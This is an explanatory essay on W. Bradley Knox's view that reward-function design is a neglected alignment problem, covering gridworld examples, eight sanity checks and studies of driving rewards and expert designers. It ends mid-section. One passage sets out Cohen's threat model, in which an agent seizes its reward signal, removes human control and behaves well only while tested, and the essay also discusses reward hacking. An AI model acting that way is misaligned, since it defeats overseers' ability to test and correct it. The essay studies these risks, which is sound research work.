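# W. Bradley Knox on reward specification as a neglected alignment problem

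## Knox's argument and the ideas it rests on

A reinforcement-learning system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. People specify what they want the system to do by writing a reward function, the rule that assigns the reward. W. Bradley Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues that researchers usually choose this function with little care. He considers choosing it well an alignment problem in its own right, meaning a problem of getting an AI system to do what people actually want.

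Knox's early research trained agents on people's judgements of their behaviour. The RLHF Book's teaching slides, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, list TAMER, a 2008 method by Knox and Peter Stone, as a forerunner of the technique now used to tune language models. Knox then worked on autonomous driving with the engineering company Bosch, and returned to academia to focus on alignment.

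### Reward in a gridworld

Knox's 2024 lecture, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, introduces the basic vocabulary with a gridworld, a toy problem in which an agent moves one cell at a time across a board towards a goal. At each step the agent observes its cell, picks a direction and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule for picking a direction in each cell. A complete run is called a trajectory, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Because chance can affect where a run starts and what a move does, the learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the average over the runs the policy might produce.

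If the designer wants the agent to reach the goal as quickly as possible, the designer can give a reward of −1 for every step until it arrives. A run of 8 steps returns −8 and a run of 20 steps returns −20, so the return is the negative of the travel time.

A reward of +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step may seem more natural, but the best policy under this rule never reaches the goal. An agent that starts five cells away and walks straight to the goal collects 5, and the run ends. An agent that alternates between stepping forward and stepping back also has 5 after ten steps, and it can carry on. Its return keeps growing the longer it delays, so a learning algorithm that settles on this behaviour has made no mistake.

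The lecture includes a subtler variant, which gives 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other step. An agent that maximizes this total walks straight to the goal. Knox still classes the reward function as misaligned because it scores the designer's intended route. If the goal moves, or if the designer was wrong about which moves lead to it, the agent will keep following the designer's mistaken route. Reward shaping means adding such hints about how to behave to a reward that measures outcomes, usually to speed up learning. Knox advises designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them."

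The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. Knox's gridworld has no discounting (γ = 1). With γ = 0.9, the −1 rule would give a run of 50 steps a return of about −9.95 and a run of 500 steps a return of −10, so a tenfold difference in travel time would barely change the return. Discounting also doesn't fix the progress reward unless it is severe. An agent standing next to the goal gets a higher return from pacing back and forth than from stepping onto the goal whenever γ exceeds about 0.62, and 0.99 is a typical setting in practice.

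### What makes a reward function aligned

Besides determining a best policy, a reward function ranks all trajectories by their return and gambles between trajectories by their expected return. Knox assumes that the human stakeholder has such a ranking too. He defines a perfectly aligned reward function as one that ranks the possible distributions over outcomes exactly as the stakeholder does.

The part about gambles is essential because a policy in an uncertain world never guarantees a single outcome. In the lecture's example, a car can reach its destination, stay parked or crash, and returns of 10, 0 and −50 put those outcomes in the right order. A policy that succeeds on 90% of drives and crashes on the other 10% has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, which is higher than the 0 for staying parked. An optimizer would therefore choose to drive, even though the stakeholder in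 the example would keep the car parked. So the reward function can rank every outcome correctly and still be badly misaligned. To bring this policy's expected return below that of staying parked, the designer would have to set the return for a crash below −90. For a stakeholder who tolerates at most one crash in a million drives, the figure would be around −10 million.

The definition assumes that people have an ordering of this sort and that rewards can express it. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Joar Skalse, whose Oxford doctorate was largely on this area, warns against taking the second assumption for granted. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the classic justification for describing preferences by expected utility, relies on several assumptions that fail in reinforcement learning, so it does not show that ordinary step-by-step rewards can capture every reasonable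 preference. Knox's definition also leaves open whose ordering counts, and it supplies a standard for success only once someone has settled that question. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, nearby pedestrians and society at large among the stakeholders of a driverless car, and expect the weight of each to differ from place to place.

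### The thesis

The argument starts from the near-truism that an optimizer is only as good as its objective. Let J(π) denote the expected return of a policy π. Changing the reward function changes J, which can change which policy ranks highest. A better learning algorithm finds the highest-ranked policy more reliably but doesn't alter the ranking. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that earns reward for progress and moves in circles to collect it repeatedly, much like the pacing agent in the gridworld. They dislike the usual names for such behaviour, "reward hacking" and "specification gaming", because these terms imply the agent is at fault when it has correctly optimized a flawed reward function.

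Knox also argues that textbooks and papers tend to take the reward function as given and concentrate on maximizing it. In Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, he and his colleagues counted four paragraphs on designing a reward when no performance measure exists beforehand. They also found no research on measuring how well a reward function fits its stakeholders' interests, and no formal account of how practitioners currently evaluate reward functions. Designers therefore improvise reward functions, which can be misaligned even if the learning works perfectly.

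Knox makes the same complaint about systems that infer what people want from what they do. Any such system needs a psychological model that links people's wishes to their behaviour. Knox told Wolman (2025), in *Good Systems Scholar Refines Alignment Research to Ensure AI Better Reflects Human Values*, that designers tend to reuse whichever model prevails in their subfield, "giving little thought to its accuracy." His example is the news feed, where recommendation algorithms often assume that people click on what they value most. People also click because something tempts them or because they cannot tell beforehand what it contains, so an algorithm built on this assumption shows users material they later regret.

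The count of four paragraphs is suggestive but weak evidence, because textbooks can be brief about subjects that the research literature treats at length. It also doesn't show how designers work. For that, the thesis relies on a later review of published driving rewards and a later study of expert designers. Some of what looks like neglect may also have been a compromise. Knox and colleagues observe that the shaping and low crash penalties in driving research partly served to help agents start learning, since a heavy penalty can teach an unskilled agent never to move.

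### Is reward design really neglected?

"Neglected" is too strong if taken literally. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had already warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that rewarding something merely correlated with good performance can backfire, and that an objective that omits an outcome expresses indifference to it. Inverse reward design, which also predates Knox's papers on the subject, treats hand-written reward functions as evidence about the one the designer meant. Knox and colleagues cite both. Research on shaping rewards without changing the best policy goes back to 1999. Reward hacking in language models became a busy research topic in 2025 and 2026.

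Skalse's theoretical work is perhaps the closest to Knox's. Part of it concerns how far a reward function can depart from the ideal one before maximizing it does harm. This departure is hard to measure because multiplying every reward by a thousand changes the numbers greatly but leaves the ranking of policies the same, while replacing a reward of +0.001 with −0.001 barely changes the numbers but reverses the ranking. Skalse reports substantial progress on such questions and thinks a mathematical theory of outer alignment (the problem of specifying what we want) could be one to three years away if the area got a bit more attention. But he also says that "not many people work on it", which at least partly supports Knox's claim that the problem is neglected.

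Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. By his rough estimate, a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximize it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers interested in AI study how the brain learns from its innate rewards but hardly anyone studies the rewards themselves. His aim is more ambitious than Knox's. He wants a reward function that would lead a future human-level agent to care about human welfare for its own sake, and he thinks nobody knows what that function would be. One of his examples also shows a problem with Knox's rule about measuring outcomes. A sensible-sounding penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, because the reward function can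 react only to lies that somebody detects.

Byrnes expects the field to return to reinforcement-learning agents after a detour through language models. But language models are already trained partly with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, as the RLHF Book slides describe. A reader commenting on the essay argues that the complaint also applies to language models, because most alignment work on them examines how existing reward schemes behave and little of it tries different ones. This is one reader's impression, and there is enough recent work on reward hacking that it is hard to call the whole subject overlooked.

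Knox's claim holds up better when it concerns practice. In the lecture, he says "There are no best practices!", then adds "not yet", and he puts validated best practices first on his list of promising projects. Two years later, in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) still describe trial and error as common even among experts, but they cite Knox's own 2023 papers for this, so the statement only repeats the earlier finding. Their paper proposes a formal design process but covers only the method and its theory, which leaves open whether designers who follow it end up with better reward functions.

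Other researchers are working on reward design too, but they do not always mean the same thing by it. *RDA* (2026), a paper on an automated reward-design agent, defines the task as finding the reward function R that maximizes S(L(E, R), I), where L is the learning algorithm, E the environment, I the instruction that describes the intended behaviour, and S a score for how well the trained policy fits the instruction. Knox's definition does not include the learning algorithm. The gridworld function that gives 0 for steps towards the goal and −1 for all others could earn a perfect score under the *RDA* formula, because the trained agent behaves well, but Knox would reject it. Research of this kind can therefore grow without resolving his narrower complaint that designers have many methods for getting good behaviour out of a particular training run, but no validated procedure for checking that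 the reward function itself specifies the right behaviour.

### From reward functions to AI risk

Skalse and Knox both point out that reward matters for advanced AI because it does not limit a system to what people can already do. A system that imitates people reaches roughly their level of skill, while one that optimizes a well-posed reward can go far beyond it. Optimizing a reward can also take a system equally far in a direction nobody wanted.

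Knox connects his research to catastrophic risk in a personal statement on the page *Brad Knox*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute asked him why he cares about existential safety, meaning preventing AI from destroying humanity or its prospects. Knox writes that he has seen in his own research how misaligned AI poses significant risks, and that he fears the consequences as systems become more capable and independent. He also says most computer scientists make mathematically convenient assumptions about humans and never question them. Knox explains his motives clearly, but he does not explain how a badly chosen reward function would lead to a catastrophe, and his main example is driving.

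Knox focuses on outer alignment. He could not find a precise definition of the term, so he defined it for the lecture as the optimizer being given an aligned problem, whether or not the solution it then finds is aligned in practice.

A slide headed "Is RL unfixably unsafe?" presents a much darker view of reinforcement learning. It quotes a proposal to forbid developers from building sufficiently capable "LTPAs", or long-term planning agents. The quoted sentence appears word for word in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a policy article in *Science* whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The article argues that if such an agent's objective is to maximize its reward, the possibility that people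 will at some point withhold the reward gives it a strong incentive to take people out of the loop. Testing is unlikely to reveal the danger, as Michael Cohen explained in an interview with the Center for AI Policy. An agent clever enough to recognise a test has every reason to behave well until it is over, and a test that gave it a real chance to escape would be a disaster if it took the chance.

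Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, reads the article as holding that agents with certain capabilities should never be developed. Cohen's position in the interview is more conditional. He thinks safe long-term planning agents could exist in theory, and he would relax the rules once researchers know how to build them. Knox builds his reply on this condition. His slides quote a further passage that requires rigorous technical and regulatory work before anyone is permitted to build dangerous agents, and he comments, "This talk covers such work." The lecture closes with a similar agenda for AI safety. Researchers should expose where reward design can cause dangerous misalignment, fix it if possible, and otherwise identify where people should not use reward design. The last clause concedes a good deal to Cohen, since it allows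 that some systems may have no suitable reward function.

It does not fully meet the objection, however, because Cohen's argument applies even if the specification is perfect. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, he imagines a magic box that always correctly displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. The agent still has to receive the number, perhaps through a camera and a program that reads the digits. Everything it observes is then consistent with the idea that its goal is for high numbers to reach the program, whatever the state of the world. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that no observation can refute this idea, which gives the agent an incentive to seize control of the signal. Their conclusion assumes, among other things, that the agent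 forms hypotheses at least as well as people do, can experiment with its own inputs without losing much, and has some way of overpowering human control.

Knox's definition counts such tampering as misalignment because it covers all trajectories, including those in which the agent takes over the camera, and a return computed from the camera's readings ranks those highest. The tampering is hard to penalize, because a designer can lower the score only of outcomes that the sensors register, and an agent that controls the sensors can make them register anything. Cohen suggests changing the time horizon instead. The agent works in a sealed room, and its episode ends before anyone opens the door, so nothing that happens outside can affect the reward it is maximizing. This leaves the reward function unchanged, but it is still a choice about the problem given to the optimizer, and so belongs to outer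 alignment as Knox defines it.

Other critics doubt that trained agents will aim at reward. Training favours policies that earn a high return in the training environment, where several different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a gridworld agent learns under the correct −1 rule, always with the goal in the top right-hand corner. It may learn to head for the corner rather than for the goal itself, in which case it will go to the wrong place if somebody moves the goal. Researchers call this the inner alignment problem. Skalse says that his own agenda does not help with it and that it may be the bigger of the two problems, though he considers this unclear. Knox's definition of outer alignment excludes it.

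## Checking a reward function: the eight sanity checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for looking for faults in a reward function before training anything on it, and they apply them to published reward functions for autonomous driving. Several of the checks can be done mostly by hand. The designer imagines a few trajectories, calculates the return of each, and compares the results with what people would want.

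A reward function that fails any of the first five checks has a fault, while failing any of the last three is a warning to look more closely. An "attribute" in the table is a quantity that a reward function combines, such as speed or collisions.

| Check | What to look for | Failure means | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | Reward for how the agent behaves, with no good argument that it is harmless | Fault | Remove it, or define it separately from the true reward, use a safe method and report both returns |
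| 2. Mismatched preferences | Two trajectories that people rank one way and the returns rank the other way | Fault | Change the rewards until the rankings agree |
| 3. Undesired risk tolerance | A break-even level of risk that people would not accept | Fault | Change the rewards to match an acceptable level |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Undesirable behaviour in trained agents that raises their return | Fault | Stop rewarding that behaviour |
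| 5. Missing attributes | An outcome that matters to people but doesn't affect the return | Fault | Add the attribute |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two attributes that measure the same outcome | Warning | Remove the overlap |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | A designer who tuned the rewards to improve trained agents' performance | Warning | Use observed behaviour only to measure outcomes better, or to tune a separate shaping reward |
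| 8. Incomplete description | A paper that omits the reward function, discount factor, time-step length or conditions for ending a run | Warning | Write out the whole problem and the reasons for each choice |

### The review of driving rewards

The review covers 19 papers from 2017 to 2020, including every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that Knox and colleagues could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from venues devoted to driving. They chose 10 arbitrarily for close study and asked the authors for missing details, because only 1 of the 10 papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run. For 8 papers, the authors also explained how they had arrived at their reward functions, and all had used trial and error.

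Of the 19 papers, 13 used reward shaping and another 2 arguably did. Their reward functions encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, overtake, steer straight or avoid changing lanes. These are reasonable rules of thumb, but each can conflict with good driving. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. The count involves some judgement, because few papers state their true objective. One of the borderline papers rewards keeping to the right, which is the law in some US states and only a habit elsewhere.

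Eight of the closely studied papers used shaping, and none separated the shaping from the true reward. Only three reported their agents' returns. When an agent in one of the other five crashed often, readers could not easily tell whether it had failed to maximize its reward or had maximized a bad one.

### A crash against a parked car

In his lecture, Knox calls looking for mismatched preferences "the most powerful method I'm aware of." People find it hard to score a drive but can often easily say which of two drives is better. The review compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Presumably everyone with a stake would prefer the parked car.

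CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, came with a reward function that Knox and colleagues write as

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo.

Here Δd is progress along the route in metres, Δv is the change in speed in km/h, and Δc is the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. Δs and Δo are the changes in the share of the car that is on the pavement and in the other lane. Suppose the route is 1 km long and the car crashes after 500 m at 60 km/h, completely wrecked and entirely in the other lane. It gains 500 for progress and 3 for speed, then loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for the damage. Its return is about 501, while the parked car gets 0.

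The penalty for wrecking the car is so small that it cancels the reward for only one fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. The designer would have to set the penalty above 501 to rank this crash below staying parked.

The same comparison is possible for 9 of the 10 closely studied reward functions. In the tenth paper's task, collisions appear to be impossible. Each paper has its own scale, so the numbers below are comparable only within a row.

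| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, CARLA's own reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving, reward based on speed | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City driving, reward for matching a target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| City driving, reward for distance from obstacles | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
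| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd (LeTS-Drive) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The article prints −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, but its formula gives a different value. The table uses the formula's value, which also agrees with the rest of the article's calculation.

Seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher return than staying parked. All seven reward the car as it drives, for speed, progress or keeping its distance, and give a fixed penalty or none for a collision. The return therefore grows with the distance covered before the crash, so a penalty that is large enough after 100 m can be far too small after a kilometre.

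Arriving safely has the highest return in every row, so an agent that could always arrive safely would do so. The fault matters when safe arrival is uncertain, because under these seven reward functions driving has a higher expected return than staying parked, even when a crash halfway is very likely.

### The point of indifference

The remaining two reward functions rank the three outcomes correctly, so Knox and colleagues test them with gambles. One comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and others on crossing an intersection. It gives −0.01 for every 0.2-second time step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side.

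A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway returns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. A car that never moves reaches the 20-second time limit after 100 steps and returns −1.

Now let p be the probability that an attempted crossing succeeds. The expected return of trying is

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p).

This rises steadily from −10.1 when the car always crashes to 0.8 when it always succeeds. Staying put returns −1 whatever p is. The two are equal at exactly one value:

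p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 9.1 / 10.9 ≈ 0.835.

An agent that maximizes expected return stays where it is below 0.835 and drives above it. At 0.835 both choices have the same expected return, which is why p is called the point of indifference. People make similar judgements when they decide whether to drive in a storm, so we can compare a reward function's threshold with a human one.

To make that comparison, the reviewers convert p into distance. The ratio p/(1 − p) is about 5.06, so at the threshold the car makes roughly five successful crossings for each crash, and the crash itself adds half a crossing. On a 0.02 km route, the car therefore covers 5.56 × 0.02 ≈ 0.11 km per collision. Under this reward function, driving is worthwhile for any car that averages more than about 110 metres between collisions.

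The human benchmarks come from police-reported collisions in the United States. Society lets 16- and 17-year-olds drive but forbids them to drive drunk, so the crash rate it will accept probably lies between those of sober and drunk teenagers. The reviewers estimate the drunk rate by multiplying the sober rate by 37, a published estimate of the added risk from alcohol. None of the nine reward functions requires safer driving than a drunk teenager's.

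LeTS-Drive's reward function has the strictest threshold of the nine, at 1.02 km per collision. According to the article, it would still rank driving above staying parked for a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. Knox gives this figure as 4,000 in his statement for the Future of Life Institute, probably with the 2021 preprint in mind, where he and his colleagues give 4,666.

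Neither version explains the change, but an inconsistency in the preprint may be a clue. Its calculation for LeTS-Drive labels the route as 0.02 km long but multiplies by 0.04. Using the shorter length would halve the distance per collision and double the ratio, and half of 4,666 is 2,333, or roughly 2,000. The published figure of 2,000 is the better one to use.

These ratios are rough. The intersection route is only 20 metres long and lies entirely where collisions are common, whereas the human figures average over all kinds of road. People also have minor collisions that they never report to the police. Both points narrow the gap, but they seem unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

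### Loopholes, gaps and overlaps

Some faults appear only after training. If an agent keeps doing something undesirable, Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the estimated return of one of its trajectories with that of a copy edited just enough to remove the bad behaviour. If the original has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole.

Knox and his coauthors found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers and suspect that trial and error had already removed them. They did find a mild one in the racing game. Most versions of its reward function penalized distance from the middle of the track, and the designers noticed that their cars missed the best line partly because they kept to the middle.

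The reviewers looked for missing attributes, starting with a list of eight: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passenger experience and effects on the world outside. All 10 reward functions lacked at least one. A car rewarded only for progress, for example, may accelerate and brake harshly because its passengers' discomfort doesn't reduce its reward.

This is the least certain result in the review, because the reviewers assumed for the sake of analysis that their list of attributes was complete and had to judge whether a related measure counted. LeTS-Drive penalizes acceleration, which arguably covers some fuel use and discomfort. It doesn't cover the alarm passengers feel when a car brakes safely but later than they would have. A simulator built to study one intersection may not need all eight attributes, though a car on a public road would.

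Adding attributes can create overlaps. If a reward function penalizes both collisions and repair costs, it counts the same dent twice. Deleting either penalty would leave a gap, because repair costs don't include injuries to people and the collision penalty doesn't cover ordinary wear. The reviewers would split the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other property and damage to the car, then drop damage to the car because repair costs already cover it.

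### Objections

The main practical objection is that a heavy penalty for collisions can teach an agent never to move. The drunk teenager has very roughly one collision per 2,000 km, which in the intersection example is one per 100,000 crossings of 20 metres. To require even that standard, the designer would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000. An agent that crashed only once in 1,000 crossings would then have an expected return of about −180, against −1 for standing still. It would do better to stop driving, and would then get no more practice.

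Knox and colleagues reply that designers can begin with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves, so the agent ends up working on the correct problem. They add that the right amount of leniency depends on how well the agent currently drives, and a reward function that defines the task shouldn't depend on the agent's skill. The reply makes sense in principle, but they do not test it in the article, and they leave learning from a reward function that passes the checks to future research.

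Very large penalties can also fail because of clipping, in which software limits every reward to a fixed range. Knox warns about this in his lecture. If the range is −1 to 1, a penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision and a reward of 1 for arriving become equal in size.

Another objection is that the reviewers add up rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers trained their agents with it. Undiscounted sums are usual for tasks with a clear end, and discounting makes little difference in the two worked examples. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the CARLA crash has a return of roughly 160 instead of 501, still far above 0. The intersection threshold moves from 0.11 km to about 0.14 km per collision.

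The results are more sensitive to what "staying parked" means. In the intersection task, the car loses 0.05 in reward for each second it waits. With the 60-second limit that the same paper uses for intersections with blocked views, the parked car's return is −3 and the threshold falls to about 0.05 km per collision. If the car had to wait more than 202 seconds, even a certain crash would score higher than waiting. So a designer has to run these checks on the whole problem, including its time limit, and repeat them whenever any part changes.

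In the highway task the car cannot park, because its minimum speed is 40 km/h. The reviewers compared the crash with not sending the car out, which they valued at 0, but the agent never faced that choice in training. The comparison is fair for a designer who wants the reward function to reflect when a car should be on the road, but it shows little about how this agent would behave.

One of the nine tasks was a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards should not apply to it. Leaving it out changes the count from 7 of 9 to 6 of 8. The other tasks were also research problems, mostly in simulators, and their designers were usually testing a learning method rather than preparing a car for the road. The review is good evidence that researchers at leading venues published reward functions without making a comparison that takes a few lines of arithmetic, but it is not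 direct evidence about cars on the road today.

### Use of the checks since 2023

Autonomous driving researchers still shape their rewards. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving in the CARLA Simulator* (2025) lists heading alignment and smooth steering among the commonly used rewards. *CaRL* (2025) describes current methods as adding up many separate rewards, such as those for progress, position and orientation, and replaces them with a reward based mainly on how much of the route the car completes. An infraction either ends the run or reduces the completion score by some proportion.

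The simpler reward worked better. When the researchers increased the amount of data in each training update, a standard learning algorithm failed to optimize a popular shaped reward but optimized the new one well. The resulting agent beat other reinforcement-learning methods on a CARLA benchmark by a large margin. This supports Knox's view that researchers often don't need reward shaping.

The new reward could still fail other checks. If a reward consisted only of route completion and those two penalties, a car that crashed halfway would keep some credit for the distance it had covered, while a parked car would get none. Crashing would still rank above staying parked unless another term reversed the order.

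The preference comparison has had the clearest influence on later research. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) starts from the lecture's example of a car that arrives, stays parked or crashes, and develops the comparison into a score for how closely a reward function's ranking matches a person's. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), extends the score from tuning reward functions by hand to learning them. Shi and Knox build two of the checks into the design process by choosing attributes to avoid redundancy and setting their weights from a person's comparisons of trajectories.

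*HERALD* (2026) applies a similar idea, apparently developed independently, to rewards for language models that search for information and cite what they find. Before training, it compares pairs of responses to see whether the reward scores a clear rule violation above an acceptable answer. In its main test, *HERALD* found three loopholes. One exact check closed all of them, and two further checks added nothing. A broader and stricter reward still had loopholes, so adding penalties was not a reliable substitute for testing what the reward favours.

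## Designing a reward function by hand

### Trial and error

Most designers arrive at a reward function by trial and error. They write a candidate, pick a learning algorithm, train an agent and watch what it does. If they dislike the behaviour, they change the reward and train again. All eight driving research teams that described their process to Knox worked this way. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experienced practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

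This process tests the reward function, the algorithm and the algorithm's settings together. A change to the reward may help because it describes the task better, or only because it suits the algorithm being used. Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfitted if it does well in the setup its designer used but does worse than another reward function across a wider range of setups. Overfitting can also mislead researchers. If a team tunes a reward function with its own new algorithm and then runs an older algorithm on the same reward, the older one is at a disadvantage.

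To look for overfitting, the researchers used a small gridworld called Hungry-Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent moves, eats or drinks at each of 200 steps. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and its task is to be hungry for as few steps as possible.

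A reward function here is four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. The true aim, avoiding hunger, is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues trained ten agents on each of 5,196 alternatives using a simple algorithm, Q-learning, and ranked the reward functions by how many steps the agents spent without hunger during training. They then changed one setting, ranked the functions again, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Changing the learning rate, which controls how strongly each new experience alters the agent's estimates, gave a tau of 0.11. Changing the discount factor gave values from 0.04 to 0.12.

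The rankings also differed between algorithms. Across four algorithms and 107 reward functions that people had written, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] scored 232,055 with one neural-network algorithm, DDQN, and 107 with another, A2C. Over the 5,000 training runs, the agent averaged about 46 steps without hunger per run with DDQN and almost none with A2C.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because averages over ten agents are rough and noise pushes tau towards zero. The researchers repeated the most extreme cases many more times, and those differences remained. The discount-factor results are harder to interpret than the comparisons between learning rates and between algorithms, because changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best.

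### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people to design a reward function for the task. All had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed an in-depth course on it. Seventeen were doctoral students and seven were undergraduates, so the term "expert" slightly overstates their experience. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. The first 12 worked on a 6×6 grid and struggled, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4×4 grid.

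Sixteen of the 30 (53%) submitted a reward function that failed when the food and water were in opposite corners, 16 steps apart on the larger grid and 9 on the smaller. Even an agent that maximized the reward perfectly would have done the task badly. With the food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions worked.

The main cause was that participants misunderstood how the agent uses rewards. Most (83%) scored each state by how good it is to be in, although the agent maximizes total reward over time. Participant 25 gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty, and −1 to being both. The order is sensible, but the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

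A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the agent walks nine steps to the food without getting thirsty, eats for ten steps, then becomes thirsty and walks nine steps back. It collects 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7. If it instead spends those 28 steps drinking and is thirsty for a tenth of them, it collects about 4.8. The first total also depends on luck, because the agent has only a 39% chance of walking nine steps without getting thirsty.

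Only 30% of participants mentioned reward adding up. This percentage and the percentage who ranked the states sum to more than 100, so a few people did both. In his lecture, Knox wonders whether the word "reward" is part of the problem.

The lecture also reports that 68% of participants overfitted their reward functions. Booth and colleagues based this figure (15 of 22) only on people who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. Participant 20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. The agent spent about 28 steps per run without hunger under the first function and 0.2 under the second. The submitted numbers are up to 150 times larger, which may have disrupted the neural network's training.

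The 68% is the weakest of the three figures. The researchers set aside each participant's own algorithm, trained three standard ones on all the reward functions the person had tried, and looked for a discarded function that clearly beat the submitted one on at least one algorithm. This test detects overfitting, but it also counts people who simply chose poorly. The incentives also matter, because participants could win a $10 bonus if their agent was among the ten best, and the researchers would train that agent with the participant's own algorithm. A reward function that suited only that algorithm was therefore no disadvantage.

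The task shows that people with training in the field can get four numbers wrong on a 16-cell grid. Although every available algorithm could learn from the plain [0, 0, 1, 1], 97% of participants added shaping, so they cannot all have needed it. One small task cannot show how often professional designers make these mistakes, and this one has a known true aim, which many real tasks lack.

### Goals and rewards in the hands of non-experts

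If experts design reward functions badly, we might expect untrained people to do much worse with rewards than with goals, where they only have to list what should be true at the end. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested this with members of the public in *Goals vs. Rewards*. Participants watched a video of a robot or a self-driving car doing a task, then tried to specify an objective that would produce the same behaviour, once by ticking facts for a goal and once by filling in a table of scores for a reward function.

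In the main study, 15 people each specified three tasks. They got 21 of 45 reward functions right but only 8 of 45 goals. Many had included facts in their goals that were true only partway through the task, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot puts it down at the end. The researchers then changed the videos to highlight facts that stopped being true, and five new participants got 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards right. In a third version, 15 people scored facts alone rather than combinations of facts and actions, and 10 of 15 specifications were correct with each method. People still preferred specifying goals, and in the main study rewards took about 80% longer to specify and felt like more work.

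These results are compatible with the experts' poor performance. Rani and colleagues used tasks with no element of chance, in which the agent could not get stuck in a loop, so participant 25's mistake could not arise. They also counted a reward function as correct if it reproduced one particular behaviour, whereas the experts' reward functions had to work in every layout. Even so, the non-experts got 53% of their reward functions wrong in the main study and 33% in each of the other two versions. Because the samples were so small, the similar scores are weak evidence that the two methods are equally easy to get right.

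### Knox's design steps

Knox's lecture outlines a different way to work, which he calls a sketch of possible best practices.

1. Choose the few outcomes that separate success from failure, such as whether a car arrives, how long it takes and whether it crashes.
2. For each outcome, find something to measure at every step that adds up to the outcome over the whole run. Counting 1 per step, for example, adds up to the travel time.
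3. Combine these measures in a simple formula. Knox recommends starting with a weighted sum and "stubbornly" trying to make it work.
4. Adjust the weights until the reward function ranks outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, as the stakeholder does.
5. Evaluate the result, and return to an earlier step if it reveals a problem.

This method differs from trial and error mainly in step 4, where the designer compares imagined outcomes instead of trained agents. The quirks of a learning algorithm therefore can't influence the weights.

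In soccer, one of Knox's examples, a designer might naturally give +1 for each goal scored and −1 for each goal conceded, which adds up to the goal difference. Suppose a team can play safe and win 1–0 for certain, or attack and have an even chance of winning 5–0 or losing 1–0. The expected goal difference is 1 for playing safe and 2 for attacking, so the reward favours attacking, but a coach who cares only about winning would play safe. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number would not fix this, so the designer might return to step 1 and reward the win itself.

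Knox does not report a test of these steps. They also require outcomes the system can measure, and he lists valued outcomes that it can't measure among the unsolved problems.

### Keeping shaping separate

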